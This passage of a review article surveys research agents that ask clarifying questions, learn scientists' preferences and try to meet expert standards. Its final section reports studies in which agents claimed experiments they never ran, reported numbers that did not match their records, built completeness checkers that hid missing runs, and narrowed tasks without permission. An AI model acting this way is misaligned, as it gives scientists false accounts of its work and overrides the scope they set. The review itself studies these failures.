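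When IntentRL asked nine questions, about 36% of them matched one of the simulated user's hidden intents, and together they covered 27% of those intents. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's module were 11% and 7%. One passage in the paper swaps the definitions of these two measures, but its discussion of longer dialogues fits only the definitions used here. Asking nine questions instead of three nearly doubled the coverage, but asking twelve added little more and lowered the report score.

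The comparison also favours IntentRL in two ways. First, the simulated user's wishes come partly from the rubric that helps determine the report's score, so a good question can reveal the marking scheme. Second, the simulated user dismisses a question as unimportant if its embedding is too far from every stored intent, and the same embedding model supplied the training reward. Some of the baselines' questions may have been sensible but worded too differently to get an answer. When Luo and colleagues replaced the embedding reward with a language model's judgement, the share of matching questions fell below 4%. They take this as a sign that embeddings give a more stable reward, but it could also mean that the model had stopped learning the wording that the simulator accepts.

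PDR-Bench, which pairs research tasks with profiles of real users, avoids the rubric problem. On this benchmark, IntentRL raised the personalisation scores of all four agents by 0.4–0.8 points, from starting scores of 5.3–6.6. Qwen's built-in clarification module lowered the score from 5.7 to 4.6, so a clarification step can make personalisation worse.

The gain also depends on how vague the request is. On the original, detailed DeepResearch Bench requests, IntentRL raised the score from 45.2 to 46.8. The score of 45.2, reached without asking any questions, is about as good as the best result from a vague request followed by nine questions. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't identify the agent behind that figure, but it suggests that a user who can write a detailed request should do so.

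### Learning under a limited number of questions

IntentRL rewards the model for each question that resembles a known intent. M R and colleagues instead reward the outcome of the whole conversation and limit how many questions the model can ask. Their task is image generation, which helps because a detailed description of a photograph can serve as a complete specification.

A language model splits each image description into separate details, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrites the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then questions a simulated user who has the full description but reveals details only when asked. In training, the assistant asks as many questions as there are hidden details, although it isn't told that number. It then writes a description of the image, and its reward is the share of hidden details that this description includes.

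The assistant holds 32 conversations about the same request. Training makes its behaviour in conversation j more or less likely according to

Aⱼ = rⱼ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the group. Suppose a request for a family breakfast hides the plates on the table and a dog underneath it. If the assistant guesses the plates in every conversation, they raise every reward equally and drop out of the subtraction. If only a few conversations discover the dog, the questions that led to it get the credit. The method therefore rewards information that the assistant could not have guessed, without anyone having to label good questions.

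With a patient simulated user, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details and the untrained one recovered 28%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14% and 15% respectively, so nearly all of the improvement came from the conversation rather than better guessing.

The trained assistants were less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When M R and colleagues let them choose how many to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, the assistants stopped too early and recovered 7–13 percentage points less than with a fixed number of questions. Training with a user who might lose patience was meant to encourage the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first, but it brought no clear benefit. With impatient users, that assistant recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the one trained with patient users.

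The limit also restricts the number of questions but not the work they create. Trained assistants asked questions that were 22–37 words longer, and the simulated user's answers grew longer too. IntentRL discourages this by giving a lower reward for bundled questions. Neither reward distinguishes important details from trivial ones, though M R and colleagues found that weighting the details by a model's estimate of their importance hardly changed their results. Weighting could matter much more for a research agent, because a single detail, such as the rod's flow speed, can determine the answer.

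### Asking during the research

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent ask questions at any stage. The benchmark takes 100 requests and matching reports from DeepResearch Bench and shortens each request by 10–90%. Each model then does the research twice with the same tools, once alone and once with a simulated user. In the run with the user, the model can ask one or two questions at a time, up to once while planning, three times while researching and once before writing. GPT-5.1 plays the user and answers from the matching report, with instructions to give only general guidance.

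The score averages five measures of how well the agent's report covers the same material as the matching report. The two token columns include only the English tasks.

| Model | Alone | With a user | Gain | Turns used (of 5) | Question tokens per turn | Reply tokens per turn | Tasks with a lower score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 254 | 120 | 24 |
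| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 185 | 103 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 262 | 115 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 152 | 126 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 140 | 127 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 207 | 116 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 253 | 111 | 23 |

Consulting the user improved every model, by 6.4 points on average. Weaker models generally gained more, probably because they had more room to improve. The number of turns explains little of the difference in gains. Grok gained 8 points from about one turn per task, while Gemini gained 6.4 from more than three. Consulting the user also raised the estimated cost of a Claude report from $0.99 to $2.22, but added only half a cent to a Llama report.

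The score fell in about 20% of cases. Some of these agents may have asked a poor question or misused the reply, but others may have scored lower by chance, because research agents rarely write the same report twice. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how many scores would have fallen anyway. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean a worse report, since Feng and colleagues present the matching report as only one of several reasonable responses to the shortened request.

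They tested the timing of questions with two models on 30 tasks. For Llama, a single turn of questions during planning added 8.8 points, nearly as much as the 9.7 added by asking at every stage. Up to three turns during the research added only 4.2. For Gemini, asking during planning added 2.1 points, during the research 1.6, and at every stage 4.7. The best single time to ask was therefore at the start, which fits Gulati and colleagues' advice to settle the goal early. Gemini's results suggest that later questions can add something that an early one misses.

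### Users who already know what they want

Like the simulated requester in SCICONVBENCH, the simulated users in all three projects are given the answers in advance, as a list of intents, a full description or a finished report. The gains could be much smaller with a scientist who is still working out the goal, or the scientist could confidently answer a question asked too early and send the agent in the wrong direction.

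Luo and colleagues tested IntentRL only with simulated users. Feng and colleagues had two people answer Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks. These answers raised the average score from 71.3 to 76.8, while the simulated user's answers raised it to 78.4. The gain from human answers was about three quarters of the gain from simulated ones, but the sample is too small to show whether the difference is real. The target was still an existing report rather than something the two people needed for their own work.

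M R and colleagues ran the only substantial human test of the three, a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wished, up to 15. The final image's similarity score against the photograph rose by 0.016 with the trained assistant and by 0.009 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, participants also answered fewer questions (2.8 per round instead of 4.9) and finished faster (in 440 seconds instead of 534), even though they read and wrote more words in total.

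This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. But training raised scores on four measures of similarity by only 0.01–0.03 with people, compared with 0.04–0.20 with simulated users. The smaller gain may be partly because participants' first requests already ran to a median of 74 words, which left less to discover.

The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they knew what they wanted as fully as a simulated user does. They still left out details that a good question could draw out. The study supports asking clarifying questions when people have a clear goal but describe it incompletely. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people delegating real tasks are often unsure of their preferences or change them, which their experimental task doesn't test.

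Training with an all-knowing user may also affect which questions a model learns to ask. Asking "What will you do with the answer?" could prompt the engineer to mention the trembling rod, but the question may not resemble any intent on IntentRL's list, in which case the simulated user would dismiss it as irrelevant. In M R and colleagues' set-up, the question would use up a turn and recover nothing, because a description of a photograph doesn't normally include what the photograph is for.

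## How can an agent learn preferences a scientist has not put into words?

A scientist who can't put a number on a trade-off can often still say which of two results they would rather have. An agent can learn from such choices, or from what the scientist has written, asked for or corrected before. Both are forms of preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone values through questions, comparisons or past choices. In chemistry and materials science, scoring functions trained on experts' choices have captured judgements that standard formulas miss. There is less evidence that an agent can learn what a particular researcher wants in a report, and some preferences may not exist until the researcher has seen part of the work.

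### Learning from one choice

Suppose a chemist wants an agent to suggest which compounds to make next. Compound A scores 3 on potency and 0 on ease of synthesis, and compound B scores 2 on both. The agent assumes the chemist values each compound at its potency score plus w times its ease score, where w is unknown. At first it treats w = 0.2 and w = 1 as equally likely.

The value of A is u_A = 3 whatever the weight. The value of B is u_B = 2 + 2w, which is 2.4 or 4. A chemist with the lower weight should therefore prefer A, but people don't always choose the option they value more, especially when it's a close call. The Bradley–Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this:

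P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + exp(u_A − u_B))

If the two values are equal, the chance is one half. Here, the chemist picks B with probability 0.354 if w = 0.2 and 0.731 if w = 1. When the chemist does pick B, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(w = 1 | B) = (0.5 × 0.731)/(0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.354) ≈ 0.67

One choice raised the probability of the higher weight from 0.50 to 0.67 without the chemist having to name a weight. Choosing A would have lowered that probability to 0.29.

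### Which pair to show next

The agent can now pick another pair. The table compares four candidates, with each compound written as (potency, ease).

| Next pair | Chance of choosing the second if w = 0.2 | Chance of choosing the second if w = 1 | P(w = 1) after the first is chosen | P(w = 1) after the second is chosen | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) or (2, 2) again | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
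| (2, 2) or (2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (1, 1) or (3, 3) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| (5, 0) or (2, 5) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The last column is

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would be if the agent knew the weight.

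When two compounds have identical scores, the chemist's answer is hardest to predict, but the agent learns nothing from it because either compound is equally likely to be chosen whatever the weight. The agent also learns very little when one compound is better on both counts, because that compound will nearly always win. The last pair is the best because the agent can't yet predict the answer but could if it knew the weight. The choice is also easy for the chemist. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) likewise looks for informative pairs that people can judge with confidence, because answers to ambiguous comparisons are unreliable.

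Sometimes the scientist has no preference between two options. Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Objectives*, used pairwise choices to steer a microscope towards interesting parts of a thin film. They tested the method on existing data where the right ranking was known. When the expert had to pick a winner every time, the learned ranking barely matched the true one (a rank correlation of about 0.1). When the expert could call two measurements equally good, the correlation reached about 0.8 after 20 more rounds. Forced choices between useless measurements had apparently taught the system preferences the expert did not have.

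A chemist wants good compounds more than an accurate estimate of w, so the most informative question is not always the most useful one. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of choosing which molecule a chemist should rate next. Thompson sampling worked best in simulations of a chemist judging drug activity. It draws one plausible version of the chemist's judgement at random and shows the chemist the molecule that this version rates highest. This beat asking about the molecule with the most uncertain rating, but the advantage disappeared when the simulated chemist's answers were very noisy.

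Sundin and colleagues also tried the method with one real chemist, a co-author, who rated 100 molecules in each of three runs. The average predicted activity of the molecules the system then generated rose from 0.18 to 0.52, although one run did not improve. This was an early demonstration that a person's ratings can tune a scoring function, but a molecule's activity is a fact rather than a preference.

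### What medicinal chemists' choices revealed

The largest of these chemistry studies is *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023). Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis made more than 5,000 choices between two molecules. Choung and colleagues asked them to imagine an early stage of drug discovery and pick the molecule they would take further. The question was deliberately vague, to capture intuition. After each 1,000 answers, the researchers chose new pairs whose predicted score difference was most uncertain.

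In two trial rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When chemists saw 20 of the pairs again, their agreement with their own earlier choices was about 0.6. They were more consistent with themselves than with one another, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from lasting personal taste.

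The neural network trained on their choices ranked new pairs moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.74 after 5,000 answers (0.5 is chance), and was still improving when the data ran out. No standard computed property had a correlation above about 0.4 with the network's score. The closest was QED, a common measure of drug-likeness. The network also penalised some molecules that had passed Novartis's own filters, such as floppy ones with many different chemical features. Choung and colleagues thought it would be hard to write a rule that caught all such cases.

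Some of the other evidence for the score is less convincing. The score separated approved drugs from computer-enumerated molecules better than QED did, but the drugs were also larger, and much of the advantage disappeared among small molecules. When the team used the score to generate new molecules, they had to stop before it reached extreme values, because the generator began to produce odd or invalid structures by exploiting errors in the score.

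The score also represents the group and not any one chemist, because Choung and colleagues pooled all the answers. An earlier study, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012), fitted a separate model to each chemist's choices and found that one chose mainly by size, preferring larger fragments, while another chose mainly by polarity. Pooling can hide such differences, and an agent that used an average of these two chemists' preferences might satisfy neither of them.

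Language models could not reliably guess these preferences either. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025) tested leading models of the time on 1,000 of the Novartis comparisons, and the models' choices often matched the chemists' no better than random guessing. Newer models may do better.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, learned the preferences of one chemist working on a particular target. The chemist compared 2,200 pairs of molecules in about 10 hours, seeing each molecule's structure and properties such as its estimated binding strength, weight and half-life. A search guided by these choices examined 6% of a library of 100,000 molecules and found about 42% of the 37 known drugs for EGFR, a cancer-related protein. A search guided by binding strength alone found 22%.

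That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the chemist's judgement, because the guided search also used more properties. A simple hand-written rule using the same properties might have closed part of the gap. But the chemist's preferences were more complicated than a weighted sum like the one for compounds A and B. A model that added up separate properties predicted 61% of the chemist's choices, while one that let the importance of each property depend on the others predicted 74%.

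### When experts disagree with the formula

Experts who disagree with a standard score may be making mistakes or applying a criterion that the score lacks. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues found a way to distinguish the two in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026). They were looking for materials with flat bands, in which electrons have nearly the same energy whatever their momentum, because interactions between electrons matter more in these bands. Ten experts each judged the same 200 pairs of materials, and the majority agreed with a standard flatness score on 83% of the clear-cut comparisons.

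If the remaining disagreements were independent errors, the experts would also disagree with one another at a predictable rate:

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

where e₁ and e₂ are how often each of two experts departs from the score. Two experts who each departed from it 20% of the time would disagree with each other on 32% of pairs. The actual rate was lower than predicted for 44 of the 45 possible pairs of experts. Some of this could arise because certain comparisons are harder for everyone, but a shared criterion still showed up after Okabe and colleagues accounted for difficulty.

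A model trained on such choices helped to reveal the criterion. The standard score counts a band only if it is close to a reference energy over at least half of the sampled momentum range. The experts also valued bands that were flat over shorter stretches. Of the 796 generated materials that the model ranked highest, 221 had no band that the standard score would count. The model also favoured KCo₂As₂, a known compound that the score would discard even though earlier work had linked its unusual magnetism to a flat band. These results are good evidence that experts can share a criterion none of them has written down. They don't show that the criterion leads to better materials, since a partly flat band doesn't guarantee interesting behaviour.

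A group of experts can also be wrong. In *Pyrite* (2026), five chemists with an average of more than ten years' experience judged which of two computed positions of a molecule in a protein was closer to the one seen in a crystal, and they did no better than chance. A chemist is the best authority on which compound they would rather make, but not on how a molecule binds, so an agent that learns from choices needs to know whether it has asked about a preference or a fact.

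### Remembering instead of asking

Few scientists would compare hundreds of pairs before asking for a literature review. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, leaving out preferences hurt the performance of deep research agents less than leaving out scope, which makes a long interview even harder to justify. Using the records the agent already has about the user takes less of the user's time.

Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, built G-STEER, a system that rewrites a request before a separate deep research agent carries it out. G-STEER keeps a list of things about the user that could change the report, with the evidence for each. At every step, it can retrieve from memory, ask the user a question, or stop and write the request. For the engineer with the rod, it might find in memory that earlier projects all used water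 but nothing about the purpose of the simulation, ask about the purpose, and then write the request.

The training reward has three parts:

R = alignment − acquisition cost − penalties

Alignment is higher when the system covers factors that matter to the user and lower when it adds irrelevant ones. Asking a question carries a larger penalty than retrieving information, and repeating a step or combining several questions is also penalized. As with IntentRL, the training examples come from a graph in which one answer can make another question relevant. The system doesn't have access to this graph during use.

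On 45 test requests, G-STEER asked 4.1 questions on average and covered 42.5% of the relevant factors, weighted by importance. The strongest baseline asked 12.0 questions and covered 40.6%. Rewriting the request without asking or retrieving anything covered 33.1%. Both research agents in the test also wrote their most personalised reports from G-STEER's requests. An untrained model with the same three options never retrieved anything, so access to a memory is apparently not enough to make an agent use it.

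A similar system without memory covered 37.6% with 3.4 questions, but it also lacked the running list of evidence, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from memory. The coverage measure checks whether the rewritten request raises the right topics, not whether it gets the user's wishes right. The users were simulated, and the paper's worked example is a plan for a personal media account rather than a scientific task.

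*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory helps an agent over many sessions. Each of 100 simulated users had three preferences about how the agent should help, such as keeping answers short or ending with the key points. Each user worked through 20 problems in each of five subjects, including maths and medicine. After every session, the agent wrote down what it had learned about the user. With this memory, Llama-3.3-70B solved 46.4% of problems instead of 41.8%, and users had to enforce their preferences about twice per session instead of three times. Most of the reduction in user effort came within the first five sessions.

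The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the benefit because its users refuse to use correct help that comes in the wrong style. They also state a preference whenever the agent violates it, so the agent has to remember stated preferences more than infer unstated ones. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without it until Mehri and colleagues trained it to take better notes.

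In a follow-up study with 19 people, the typical coding conversation in the third session took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants said that memory worked less well when the type of task changed, and that repeating a preference still worked better than relying on the agent to remember it. Participants had adopted their preferences from a list for the study. The results are encouraging for learning what style of help people prefer, but they provide little evidence about learning scientific priorities, such as how to weigh speed against certainty.

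### Real researchers and simulated ones

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested MyScholarQA, a personalised research agent, with people who brought their own questions. The system reads papers a researcher has chosen and writes a profile of what the researcher knows, how they work and write, whom they write for, and what they believe. When the researcher asks a question, the system proposes actions such as adding a section on metrics. The researcher can edit the profile and the actions before the system writes its report.

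The team first used the field's usual method, with sets of published papers standing in for users and a language model as the judge. When shown a profile, the judge preferred personalised actions to generic ones 91–95% of the time. In a pilot with five real users, people liked about 60% of the personalised actions and about 60% of the generic ones. The two results are compatible because the judge assessed whether the actions fitted the profile, while the users decided whether they wanted them. But a developer who saw only the first result would probably have concluded that personalising the actions clearly improved them. All five users did prefer the personalised reports to generic ones.

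The main study involved 21 computer science researchers, each in a 90-minute interview. They were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. Balepur and colleagues went through the rest of the 1,044 judgements and found nine common faults that their automatic measures had missed:

- Profiles used the wrong terms for the researcher's field, applied something from one paper to all of their work, presented ordinary conventions of the field as personal traits, or drew false contrasts.
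- Proposed actions were too narrow, the most common complaint about them (44%), or strayed from the question (24%).
- Reports were too vague, came in the wrong format, or ignored part of an action the researcher had approved.

An automatic check had rated 97% of the statements in the best model's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. A profile can evidently match someone's papers and still misdescribe the person. The one warning sign in the simulated tests was that personalised actions contradicted the question more often (16–28%) than generic ones did (7–11%).

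Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict whether a researcher had liked an output. The models saw what the researcher had seen, along with six worked examples. None did significantly better than always answering "liked", which would have been right two thirds of the time. More training might help, but this result is a serious problem for research that relies on a language model to decide what users want, including most of the evidence for G-STEER.

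The researchers also disliked the clarifying questions in existing tools, because they had to explain their needs again for every query. Many preferred to set up a profile once and then choose from proposed actions. This preference supports using memory, provided the user can see and correct it. An uncorrected profile that lists a researcher's opinions could nudge an agent towards the result the researcher hopes for. The sample was small, though, and the participants were freelancers who rated the reports during an interview and didn't use them in their work.

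### Preferences that form during the work

All of these methods assume that a preference exists before the agent measures it. Sundin and colleagues state this as a simplifying assumption, and the basic Bradley–Terry rule also gives each option a fixed value. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so the answer depends on the question and the alternatives.

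*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the compromise effect, in which adding a third option makes the middle one more attractive. A chemist might prefer compound A to compound B, which is easier to make but less potent, then switch to B after seeing a third compound that is very easy to make and barely potent. If A and B had fixed values, the third compound could not change which one the chemist preferred.

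Fourati and colleagues apply this idea to work with AI. They argue that some targets become definite only through the work, and distinguish three cases. A target is *revealed* when the person already had it but couldn't express it, like the flat-band experts' shared criterion. It is *refined* when a broad aim gains specific criteria, as when "promising compounds" comes to mean ones a student could make in a month. It is *constituted* when the work changes what counts as success, as when an unexpected side effect turns a search for a drug into a study of how the side effect arises.

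Fourati and colleagues accept the objection that the preference was there all along and the person only discovered it for revealed targets, but not for the other two. A stronger objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what the person would end up wanting and produce it immediately. They reply with the example of a user who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop but would come to want a quiet neighbourhood café after seeing many versions. If the system produces the café at once, the user may reject it because they haven't made the comparisons that would have changed their mind.

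That reply works best for matters of taste. A scientist who receives an unexpected but better research question, along with the evidence for it, may well accept it without retracing every step. Fourati and colleagues argue conceptually and report no experiment, and choices alone can't easily settle the matter. When Choung's chemists reversed an earlier choice, they might have changed their minds or just found the pair hard to judge. But their repeated choices agreed better than they would have if the chemists had no stable preferences at all.

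Changing preferences are still a practical problem for an agent that learns from past choices. Suppose the chemist picks (2, 5) over (5, 0), which raises the probability of the higher weight on ease to 0.94. An outside laboratory then takes over the synthesis, so ease hardly matters, and the chemist picks the more potent compound from a similar pair. The update lowers the probability only to 0.67, and the agent keeps favouring compounds that are easy to make. The agent would do better to give old answers less weight, or to ask whether something has changed.

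When a preference is unfinished, elicitation is still useful, but mainly for helping the scientist form the preference rather than for measuring it. Real candidates are better for this than hypothetical ones because they show which trade-offs arise. If every potent compound is easy to make, the chemist never needs to decide how much ease matters. The agent should also show a wide range of options, since its selection can influence what the scientist comes to want. A rough early result that gave the frequency of the vortices as well as a yes or no might be enough to make the engineer with the rod think of the rod's natural frequency.

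## Can an agent meet a quality standard that nobody wrote down?

On open-ended research, agents have so far fallen short of experts' standards, whether or not those standards were written down. In one study, agents received two research questions with only general criteria for success, and the researchers behind the questions rejected both papers. In another, scientists stated all their conditions in advance and none of 135 papers met them all, so ignorance of the standard can't explain that result. Agents do also misjudge what scientists want, and the best evidence is the corrections scientists made when an AI drafted their requirements.

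### Not knowing a standard and not meeting it

Suppose the engineer with the rod won't believe any verdict without a second run on a finer mesh, but doesn't say so. One agent runs a single mesh because it doesn't know that the engineer expects two. Another agent knows, starts the finer run, sees it crash, and reports the first result anyway. The engineer gets the same inadequate report from both. Mentioning the second mesh in the request would have improved the first agent's report but not the second's.

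To tell the two failures apart, a researcher could run the same agent on the same task with and without the standard in the request. Let U be the agent's average score when the standard is unstated and S its average score when it is stated, where 1 is full marks. The shortfall then has two parts:

1 − U = (S − U) + (1 − S)

If the agent scores 0.5 without the standard and 0.8 with it, leaving the standard out lowered the score by 0.3. The agent lost the other 0.2 by failing to do what the request plainly asked. The 0.3 reflects more than ignorance of the standard, because a written standard can also get an agent to act on something it had already learned but wouldn't otherwise have used. Su and Cardie's models, for example, could recognise many ambiguous questions but answered them anyway.

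The two main studies of open-ended research each cover only one side of this comparison.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to U in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

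They did this with two papers. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that raises an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

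Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits, GPU time and web access. Part of the standard was written down. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to aim for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and to expect grading by its review form, which covers quality, clarity, significance and originality. But a form like that doesn't specify which datasets a specialist would find convincing, or how many failed attempts justify a negative conclusion.

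The authors rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and they said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours.

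The TabPFN agent then wrote a paper arguing that a detector gains nothing from access to the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, agreed from his own experience that the particular signals the agent had tried don't work. But he objected that the agent had concluded from a few failures that no internal signal could work, which he called "highly non-scientific". He also wanted more tests on data that had shifted naturally. The agent had run a few of these at the end, and the AUROC of the detector it recommended fell from 0.76 on synthetic shifts to 0.60 on real ones.

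At least one failure seems to have come from not knowing what the authors wanted. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, said in an aside that it "basically misses the point of our paper". He and his colleagues wanted a space of traits that people could search and optimise over when training future personas. The request was for a way to induce traits and for evidence about whether they combine, but it didn't mention that purpose, which Taylor's librarians would probably have asked about.

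The agents also missed requirements that were written down. The TabPFN request called for a contribution that depended on something special about this type of model, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on older methods. The agent ended up recommending a test that uses only the model's predictions and would also work with other classifiers. Both agents also exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore. They left more than half of their API credits unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the broken rules to instruction drift, in which an agent gradually loses track of its instructions over a long run.

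The agents also received accurate criticism. A reviewing subagent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections the authors later made, including that the personality traits were hand-picked and measured with a fixed word list. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The agents may still have misjudged how serious the criticisms were, since an agent can know every fault in a paper without knowing which ones would make a reviewer reject it. The subagent listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject", while the authors thought the papers were nowhere near acceptance.

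To check that the model or its harness wasn't responsible, Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better in one respect, finding and using a real dataset that had shifted. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. Its paper had no new contribution, badly formatted figures and no appendices. This is Kirgis and colleagues' own assessment, and they report no score from the TabPFN authors.

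Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim. These problems probably affect the reviewers' reasons more than their verdicts, which weren't borderline.

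### Fifteen problems with the conditions written out

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the quality standard along with the task. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and said what each follow-up had to achieve to succeed. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification that listed the success conditions, the files to submit and the rules of conduct. The grading rubrics contained no hidden conditions.

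One task concerns a method for training models of the forces between atoms. The method uses random probes to learn the curvature of the energy. For full credit, the agent has to cut the number of probes at least fivefold, match the original method's accuracy on three test sets, and keep the variance of the training gradient at most twice the original's.

*Into the Unknown* had nine agents write 15 papers each, 135 in total, though some passages refer to 105 submissions, apparently left over from a version with seven agents. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and a majority decided each item. A paper was valid only if it passed every item on integrity, completeness and the scientist's success conditions, and none of the papers did.

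| Agent | Integrity items passed (%) | Scientists' criteria passed (%) | Papers passing every integrity item (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of success conditions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 0 |
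| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 51.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |

The result of zero is less surprising given the all-or-nothing rule, since an agent that met each of 20 independent conditions 84% of the time would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's scores may be slightly too high, because the same model did the grading.

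In 128 papers, the agent failed to supply adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. A researcher might forgive a human collaborator for that. But the agent also broke a requirement about method or protocol in 120 papers and missed the scientific targets in 83.

The integrity failures are harder to excuse. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity item. In 90 the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers didn't match the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Few scientists would think to write down that a paper mustn't describe experiments that never ran, but these agents' instructions set out the rules of conduct, and most of the agents broke them.

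Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. An AI model made a first pass, and three of the researchers checked its findings. They looked for three behaviours:

- In 58 runs, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that the work was complete. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the script that launched its runs, then built its completeness checker from the same list. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished.
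- In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that its new method was worse than the baseline on all three additional materials, and then started on the paper.
- In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission, by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a smaller goal.

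In the third behaviour, the agent changed the task rather than misunderstanding it, because the scientist had stated the scope. This occurred in 12 of the 17 audited runs by DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, but in only 9 of the 47 by Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit included no runs by the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't explain why they fell short.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain any of them. The agents had no deadline, and Lee and colleagues could relaunch each one for up to five rounds to improve its work. For a given agent, longer runs didn't produce better papers.

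Some of the conditions, however, may be impossible to meet. Nobody had carried out these follow-ups before, so nobody knows whether a fivefold reduction in probes is achievable at the required accuracy. If it isn't, an honest and thorough account of the failure would be good science but would still fail the condition. Having human researchers attempt the same tasks would have shown how demanding the conditions are, but the study didn't do this.

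Even so, the results rule out missing instructions as the full explanation for the shadow evaluations, because agents still fell short of expert-level research when they were told what experts want. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, also took part in this study. When given the conditions, it met 60% of the scientists' criteria and failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, so 1 − S in the formula is large.

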